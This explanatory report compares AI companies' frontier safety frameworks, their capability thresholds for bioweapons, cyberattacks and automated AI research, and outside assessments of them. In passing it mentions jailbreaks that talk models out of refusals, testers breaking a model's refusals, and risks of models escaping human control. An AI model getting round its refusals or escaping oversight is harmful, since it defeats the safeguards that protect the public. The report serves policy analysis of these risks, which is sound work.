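# Whether AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks are converging on shared standards

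## What frontier safety frameworks are, and what it would mean for them to converge

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The main risks are serious cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so speed up AI progress. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

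The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that companies wrote most of these policies voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. The policies look much alike at first, but it is harder to tell whether they are becoming a shared standard, partly because the term can mean several things.

### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place first". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one at length. The example here is invented and shorter, but it follows the same steps.

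A company called Alder starts by identifying a threat. It worries that someone with a biology degree but no weapons experience could produce a dangerous virus by using a chatbot as a tutor. A single fact from the chatbot would not matter much, since textbooks already contain plenty. Alder is more worried that the chatbot could provide expert help whenever the person needed it, catching and correcting each mistake.

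Next, Alder sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will consider a model to need stronger safeguards. A model meets Alder's threshold if it can coach a biology graduate through making a known dangerous virus, with a substantial chance of success.

Nobody can test that directly, because the test would mean making the weapon. Alder instead recruits graduates to grow a harmless virus that involves some of the same difficult steps. Half of them can use the model and half have only the internet. The difference in performance between the two groups is the model's uplift. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so Alder first gives the model a written test that is easier than the real task. If the model fails the written test, it probably could not help anyone do the real task. This inference holds only if the testers have tried hard to bring out everything the model can do, which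 people in the field call elicitation. Alder also leaves a buffer by acting when results come near the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model has passed it.

Suppose the new model does reach the threshold. Alder's policy now requires two safeguards. Users must be unable to get virus-making help from the model, even with jailbreaks, the patterns of dialogue that talk a model out of its refusals. And Alder must keep the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group could not steal them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals. (An open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, fits badly into this scheme for the same reason.)

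Alder's outside testers get past the model's refusals in an afternoon, so Alder decides to postpone the release. If Alder had also been unable to protect the model's weights, its policy would have required it to stop developing the model until it could protect them.

People who disagree about when or whether dangerous models will arrive can accept the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect such models soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think they will never arrive are agreeing to little more than the cost of testing, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out. But at every step Alder made a judgment that another careful company could make differently. It chose a graduate rather than a complete novice, chose the internet as the comparison, and left "substantial" without a number.

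### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Anthropic published the first policy on September 19 of that year, and a week later came the general account, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It asked a developer to settle five matters:

- which observations would show that building more capable models had become unsafe;
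- which protections the developer needs against those dangers;
- how it will catch early warning signs;
- whether it is prepared to pause if the protections are not ready;
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR presented voluntary promises as a first step and as practice for later rules, and did not expect them to contain the risk. Several developers would adopt policies, third parties would compare and criticize those policies, and regulators could then draw on whatever had worked. The plan therefore included some kind of convergence from the start, but only after a period of experiment.

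Anthropic adopted its policy without waiting for rivals. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever model capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* says the government was meanwhile encouraging AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023.

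OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covered similar risks, but the company did not yet say which safeguards each level would require and planned to decide case by case.

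The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included the three pioneers as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them, and give examples. The company would also assess how close its models were to the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

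That is a strong promise about procedure, but it leaves most of the substance open. The companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but each would set its own thresholds. A footnote allowed them to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. Shared risk thresholds would settle some of what the promise leaves open, and 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

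That footnote leaves wide latitude because there is more than one kind of threshold. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes thresholds that treat the amount of computing power used in training as a rough proxy for danger. Alder's threshold described an ability. A third kind states the unacceptable risk directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider this approach more principled because it addresses what people actually care about. But it requires estimating that likelihood, and there is little data on attacks that have never happened.

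### A common scale for protecting model weights

Companies have a scale they could all use to grade their security against theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from an American research organization, proposed the scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of attacker the security should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions with the attackers' approximate resources, and extends the scale from weights to research know-how.

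- **SL1** should stop amateurs, such as one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- **SL2** should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, of the sort a single capable hacker could mount in several weeks with up to $10,000.
- **SL3** should stop criminal hacking groups with about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million, and also disloyal employees, who have less money but better access.
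- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, on the order of 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and the help of a government.
- **SL5** should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its argument for having a scale also applies to convergence, because organizations that define security for themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough. That may be acceptable when a company is risking only its own money, but it is less so when what is stolen could help someone attack the public.

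Two companies that both aim for SL4 might still build quite different defenses. RAND lists measures for each level but says that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed more and more about the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

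### Absolute and marginal risk

A threshold defined in terms of "increased" risk needs a baseline. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses on its own, regardless of what else is on the market. Marginal risk is the risk one company's model adds to the risk that other available models already pose.

A model's absolute and marginal risk can differ widely. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent without any AI models, and one company's model raises it to 3 percent. A rival then releases an equally capable model. Attackers gain little from having a second model, so the chance rises only to 3.1 percent. The second model is as dangerous as the first in absolute terms, but its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

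The marginal view has some merit. If the rival held its model back, its customers would lose a useful product and the world would be barely safer. But if every company reasoned this way, twenty such releases would together add two points, as much as the first model did, without any company crossing a line set at half a point. Worse, the first company to release a dangerous model with poor safeguards lowers the marginal risk of every model after it.

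The frameworks have used some form of marginal reasoning from early on. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) limited catastrophic risk to devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats frameworks as especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. How much risk counts as marginal depends heavily on the date of the comparison. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI measured help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured added harm against a world without generative AI. A baseline of whatever people can already get moves with every release, but a rival's new release cannot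 move either of these, so in practice they work much like absolute measures.

### Four levels of agreement

Two companies' frameworks can match at four levels, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. **Risks.** Both companies name the same dangers.
2. **Thresholds.** Both draw the line at the same ability, for the same kind of attacker and against the same baseline.
3. **Measurement.** Both would test a model in such a way that they reached the same verdict on it.
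4. **Consequences.** Both would then have to do the same things, including stopping in the same circumstances.

Suppose Alder and a rival company, Birch, both list biological weapons among their risks but set different thresholds. Alder's threshold is based on how much a model helps a biology graduate, compared with the internet alone. Birch's is based on how much it helps an expert with a doctorate, compared with the best models already on sale. A model that helps graduates a lot but experts not at all would cross Alder's threshold but not Birch's. A quick comparison of the risks each company lists would still count the two as agreeing.

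So Birch copies Alder's wording. Alder runs its laboratory trial and finds that graduates do far better with the model than without it. Birch uses a written test and leaves the model's refusals switched on, so the model refuses half the questions, scores badly and appears harmless. Birch then copies the trial as well, and both companies find that the model has reached the threshold. Alder's policy requires SL3 security and forbids release until outside testers have tried and failed to break the refusals. Birch's policy requires only "appropriate safeguards", so Birch decides that a filter on incoming questions is appropriate and releases the model the same week.

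The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a milder version of this gap. All three covered the risk of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, but the Carnegie Endowment observed that only Anthropic and OpenAI tied specific safeguards to specific levels of capability.

### A common floor, and what companies actually do

Convergence could mean identical rules, or it could mean a common minimum that every developer must meet and may exceed. If the minimum for a model that can coach biology graduates is SL3, and Alder chooses SL4 while Birch stays at SL3, their frameworks differ but both meet it. Only differences below the minimum would then matter for safety. Developers would still have to agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. If Birch could choose a test that its model is sure to fail, the model would not count as dangerous and Birch would not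 have to meet SL3.

People disagree about whether companies should want more uniformity yet. METR valued the early policies partly because different groups could design, try out and revise them quickly while the science of testing was very new. A rule requiring every company to use the same test in 2023 would probably have locked in a bad one. RAND's worry about wildly different conceptions of security is a reason to want more uniformity, since outsiders suffer much of the harm from one company's mistake. A shared minimum standard would partly address both concerns, provided that somebody can say where to set it.

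Companies can also adopt the same text and behave differently. METR's 2023 proposal allowed for what is now known as a competitor clause, which makes a company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. A developer could keep scaling if it thought the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Two companies could adopt that clause word for word and act in opposite ways because they judged their rivals differently.

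Loose wording has a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies and found many commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept them. Companies' conduct can also be more alike than their written frameworks. Bengio and colleagues reported that during 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. These companies' written thresholds for such help still differed at the time.

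## Who has published a framework, and how complete each one is

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine components and quoted passages from the policies to illustrate them. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight (METR calls it accountability) and a way of revising the policy. Eleven explained how they would protect model weights; Naver, a South Korean internet company, did not. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and nine indicated when or how often they would test, though each group of nine was different. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a reassuring test result is weak evidence.

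Based on these findings, six companies have frameworks with all nine parts: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has seven parts and xAI has six. Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA have five each, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has four.

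Apart from safeguards, the parts that every company included are fairly easy to promise. A company can commit to reviewing its policy every year without delaying any product. Companies tend to leave out thresholds, serious elicitation and conditions for stopping, all of which could delay a product.

METR also recorded which risks each company covers. Eleven of the twelve include biological weapons in some form. Within the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category, Magic and G42 cover only biological weapons, OpenAI and Meta add chemical weapons, and most of the others cover all four. Ten companies include cyberattacks, but only half (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic) cover automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation, and only a few companies mention models that escape human control. Cohere, the only company that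 leaves out biological weapons, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

METR's tally is useful for finding gaps. If a company has written nothing about when it would stop development, nobody can hold it to anything on that point. But a page of detail and one hedged sentence count the same in METR's tally. The tally also describes the policies in force in December 2025, when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. METR's *Published company policies* now shows version 3.4. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally between those versions, so a recount might no longer find eight companies with conditions for halting development.

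### Scoring what the companies wrote

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much each company had actually committed itself to. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, and they updated the study in 2026. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, which made 780 separate judgments. The criteria fall into four dimensions with equal weight:

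- **Risk identification** is about how a company finds and describes the dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** is about how much risk it will accept, and how it turns that into thresholds.
- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards, protection of model weights, and checks that these keep working.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object, and who audits.

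Each criterion comes with a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company has stated the most risk it is willing to accept in each area. The company could give an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario. It scores 0 percent if it never raises the matter, 10 percent for a bare mention and 25 percent for a partial answer, with further levels at 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed every score for consistency.

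The overall scores are low, with a median of 18 percent. The table sets them beside the number of parts that METR found.

| Company | Parts present, of nine | Parts missing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | none | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | none | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | none | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | none | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | none | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | none | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | halting development | 18% |
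| xAI | 6 | halting development, elicitation, test timing | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, test timing | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | halting deployment, elicitation | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, test timing | 8% |

The six companies whose frameworks have every part score between 18 and 34 percent, so completeness is a weak indicator of how much each part contains. Accountability is the clearest example. METR found it in all twelve frameworks, but seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, score zero for internal audit of their AI risk management, and eight score zero for having an executive in charge of risk. The provisions that count as accountability also vary in how specific they are. At OpenAI, a board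 committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them, whereas Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

The median company scores between 16 and 21 percent on all four dimensions, with risk identification lowest and risk treatment highest. The dimensions differ much more in a composite of the best score any company achieved on each criterion, and the lowest is then analysis and evaluation, at 39 percent, compared with 47 for identification, 54 for treatment and 75 for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance practices from banks, airlines and nuclear operators but mostly have not, while good methods for setting tolerable levels of AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, frameworks could converge soonest on governance.

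Across all four dimensions the composite scores 54 percent, three times the median. That number also bears on convergence. If all twelve companies had settled on the same practices, combining the best of each would give a result hardly better than the best single framework. In fact it beats Anthropic's by twenty points, so the companies are strong in different places. (The true gap is probably somewhat smaller. Picking the highest of twelve judgment calls on every criterion also picks up the graders' more generous moments.)

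Sixteen of the 65 best scores belong to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which the study treats as the leaders in capability. G42 is the only company with a proper management committee for AI risk, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and Naver's board makes the final decision on risk. The leaders could copy all three practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal.

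Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the twelve companies have no process for discovering kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three barely mention one. No company scores as high as 25 percent for stating how much risk it will tolerate in terms an outsider could check. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6 percent, because companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

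### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies and looks beyond their frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The index's summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They judged companies against an absolute standard and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades.

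Reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. They found Anthropic's the most detailed and liked Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels. Their complaints were mostly about who has the authority to make decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release. xAI names no decision-maker, which led reviewers to call its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also objected that the frameworks seldom set quantitative thresholds.

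The other four companies have no framework. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed at Seoul as Zhipu AI, and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- in this column. DeepSeek and Mistral AI got an F. Reviewers gave some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments, although one dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Half a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI each a D+. The leaders' grades have since diverged slightly. Anthropic's rise may not reflect approval of its new policy, since the same panel sharply criticized the company for withdrawing its promise to pause. A new panel member or a different weighting could also produce a one-step change. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still presenting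 the summer edition as its current index.

### Objections to the scores

Both assessments grade documents, which can be better or worse than a company's practice, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their method would underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that promises a lot. xAI, for instance, had undertaken to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing. Under this method, a company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) likewise saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice across the industry.

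The scores can be defended on the grounds that the document is the part outsiders can see, and that vague promises are a fault in themselves when regulators have begun to rely on them. I think that defense is right, but it doesn't show that a company with a higher score is safer.

 The scores can tell a reader which promises a company has made, and very little about whether it keeps them.

The choice of standard is harder to defend. SaferAI wrote the standard behind the 65 criteria, adapting it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational. A company might reasonably think that estimating a probability for an unprecedented attack implies false precision, and it would lose marks for saying so. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Google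 DeepMind's. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favoritism. Campos (2025), SaferAI's founder, said in *The EU Code of Practice* that the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI had largely improved on SaferAI's standard.

The Index is also not a fully independent check, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Its own panel did only the grading. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two assessments were independent.

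They disagree about the middle of the ranking. Stelling and colleagues place Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta describes its threat scenarios more explicitly and hedges less, but a one-point difference isn't meaningful on a scale that moves in steps of 10 to 25 points. The Index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent for their wider conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's lead over most others is large enough to take seriously, and so are the gaps that almost every company shares.

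### Developers without a framework

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and their frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the UK government added several Chinese companies, including MiniMax, to the list of signatories only on the Friday before the summit opened.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not, and puts IBM and Samsung in between. IBM summarized its existing AI governance without specifically addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling and colleagues named the same six in 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and have not published a framework either. The table shows the eight developers without a framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai were last checked in June 2026,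 and the rest earlier that year.

| Developer | Home | Signed at Seoul or later | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | China | yes | Yi |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | no | Qwen |
| DeepSeek | China | no | DeepSeek |
| Inflection AI | United States | yes | none |
| MiniMax | China | yes | MiniMax |
| Mistral AI | France | yes | Mistral |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | yes | Falcon |
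| Z.ai | China | yes | GLM |

Seven of the eight developers without a framework have released open-weight models, as have companies with frameworks, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot add a filter or cut off a user, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough to release. These seven have published no threshold that outsiders could use to judge that decision.

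Mistral promised at Seoul to say at what point a model becomes too risky to release, but it has not done so. The omission matters because Mistral is now building a model to fill a gap left by Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in spring 2026, and Mistral responded by developing a model for the banks that had been left out, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French legislators that relying on Mythos to scan military source code would create an irreparable dependency. His argument about sovereignty is serious, though nobody yet knows how Mistral's model would compare with Mythos.

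Newer developers are harder to count because METR lists companies without a framework only if they signed the Seoul commitments, and the Index covers only nine companies. A young company far behind the leaders may not need much of a policy yet, and METR has written a sample framework for that situation. Magic, for example, outlined the threats in its policy and promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. This approach works only if the company notices in time that it has caught up.

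### Chinese frameworks and commitments

None of the three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) has published a framework, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that releases its own open-weight models, wrote and published one with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that this framework requires developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The piece also reports that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for the most advanced systems, at around 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

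The article presents these documents as evidence that the major powers are coming to agree on the most serious AI risks. The documents support the claim that there is agreement on which dangers to worry about and on testing before release, but they do not commit Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai to setting their own thresholds or to any particular response when a model reaches one.

Chinese companies have some grounds for arguing that a voluntary policy would add little because their government sets the rules. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 report found that binding rules on labeling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Its 2026 reviewers, however, described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". The strength of the companies' argument depends largely on whether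 official guidance covers those risks. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, which covers training data, model safety and safety assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), the standard does not mention frontier risks.

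## How the capability thresholds compare

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have thresholds for biological weapons, and the lowest one at each company describes much the same case, in which a model gives dangerous help to people with modest skills or resources. The companies agree less about cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no threshold. On automated AI research, AI progress would have to become twice as fast to meet Anthropic's threshold and five times as fast to meet OpenAI's.

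The tables below compare the thresholds in five companies' latest frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). METR found in 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon, which are not in the tables, also have thresholds and cover all three dangers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is meant to identify highly capable models before the risks emerge, and leaves less capable ones to the company's general AI rules.

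The tables also record whether each threshold describes a capability or an outcome. Testing can determine whether a model has a capability, such as teaching a beginner to open most locks, but predicting whether it would cause an outcome, such as many more burglaries, also requires estimates of how many people want to burgle houses and how many houses have alarms.

### Biological and chemical weapons

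| Company and level | Whom the model would help | Compared with | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | nothing stated | capability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | a well-resourced team | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | capability |
| OpenAI, High | novices with a basic relevant technical background | the tools available in 2021 | capability |
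| OpenAI, Critical | experts, or nobody if the model can do the work alone | nothing stated | capability |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | actors with low to medium resources | a world without generative AI | outcome |
| Meta, High | small groups of low or moderate skill, or well-resourced experts | existing tools, without general-purpose AI | outcome, through described scenarios |
| xAI | malicious actors | nothing stated | no level set |

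Similar labels can refer to different levels of capability. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but its level for these weapons is close to OpenAI's High threshold and well below OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google has not published a level for helping experts make new weapons.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share a general meaning, but that this convergence is only textual. Anthropic's experience supports that conclusion. In April 2026 it acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and that many models already on the market would cross its threshold for novel weapons if the wording was read literally. The next month it rewrote the novel-weapons threshold, which a model now crosses only if it can replace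 one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

The wording matters in classifying a hypothetical model that gives people with basic technical training significant help in producing a known biological threat but gives experts no help with anything new. Only OpenAI's wording makes this model quick to classify. It is High because a novice could use it to create a known threat and could not have done so with the tools available in 2021.

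The model probably reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. But Anthropic's wording covers making or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped only with production would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's.

Google's verdict would depend on how much extra harm its analysts expect from people with low to medium resources. If they expect harm on a severe scale, the model reaches the Critical Capability Level. If they expect significant but not severe harm, it reaches only the Tracked Capability Level, a lower tier that Google added in April 2026. If they expect hardly anyone to attempt an attack, the model might reach neither level, even though it is just as good a tutor.

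Meta would rate a model High if its release could "substantially contribute" to a small group's success at complex biological work. It would rate the model Critical if continued development alone could contribute to an attack, or if its release would "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned form of release.

xAI has no label to give. It would decide whether the risk that remained after safeguards was acceptable, with reference to "risk tiers" that it does not define. Its previous policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), had a number: a model could go on release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That number measured how often the model refused, however, and not what it knew. A brilliant virologist of a model and an ignorant one would both have passed by refusing 96 questions in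 100. By dropping the limit, xAI gave up a definite number, although the questions came from an internal test and the limit had never been a capability threshold.

If several rivals already sold equally helpful models, OpenAI and Google would still reach the same conclusions about whether a model crosses their thresholds, because their baselines are fixed. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline, so "significantly help" could mean compared with a textbook or compared with a rival's chatbot. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by using the fixed baseline it already has for novel weapons.

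### Cyberattack

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main forum, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the group's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic is a member but has never set a threshold for that risk. It once listed cyber operations as a danger whose threshold it had yet to work out, then dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but no result obliges it to add safeguards under its voluntary policy.

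OpenAI defines its two cyber levels, High and Critical, by what a model can do. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, with no human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Neither definition specifies an attacker, and the only baseline is the reference to "existing" bottlenecks in the definition of High.

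Google has one level, defined by outcome. A model reaches it if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that automates the discovery of flaws could therefore reach OpenAI's High level when tested but remain below Google's if Google expects defenders to fix the flaws first with similar tools.

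Meta lists three outcomes, each involving large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. One comes from breaking into organizations with typical security. Another comes from automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. The third, which only Meta includes, comes from scams, including fraud in which AI grooms victims over a long period and moves the money. In each case, the attack must take much less money or time than it would without advanced AI. xAI writes that frontier models can already give meaningful uplift in developing exploits and running attacks, but does not say how much uplift would be too much.

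The companies with outcome thresholds don't specify how large the outcome must be. Google attaches no figure to "severe", nor does Meta to "significant financial loss". OpenAI, whose thresholds describe capabilities, does define severe harm, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Outcome thresholds need figures more, because a test can show whether a model automates an attack without an estimate of the damage, but nobody can decide whether harm is severe without some idea of the amount.

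Google's and OpenAI's cyber levels are most similar at OpenAI's High, which leading models have already passed. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the higher Critical level. Google has no cyber level that high, and Anthropic and xAI have no cyber levels at all. Meta's Critical rating also covers cyberattacks, but it applies the same general test as for biological weapons and does not describe a more advanced hacking ability.

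### Automated AI research

| Company and level | What has to happen | Compared with | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by replacement | models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | its human staff | capability |
| Anthropic, by acceleration | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | the pace without much AI help | outcome |
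| OpenAI, High | a model is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | the researchers' 2024 baseline | capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | an AI research scientist is better than any human, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time for several months | the pace of 2024 | either |
| Google, acceleration | the company has used a model to speed up AI progress substantially | historical rates | outcome |
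| Google, automation | a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | the human team | capability |
| Meta, loss of control | new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them | its own evaluation process | outcome |
| xAI | no level set | | |

Anthropic explains its doubling test with an example. Suppose that in a normal year AI developers use three times as much computing power and also become three times as efficient at turning it into capable models. The two gains multiply, so the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an effective scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. A scaleup of 18, twice the normal gain, would be a much smaller speed-up. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

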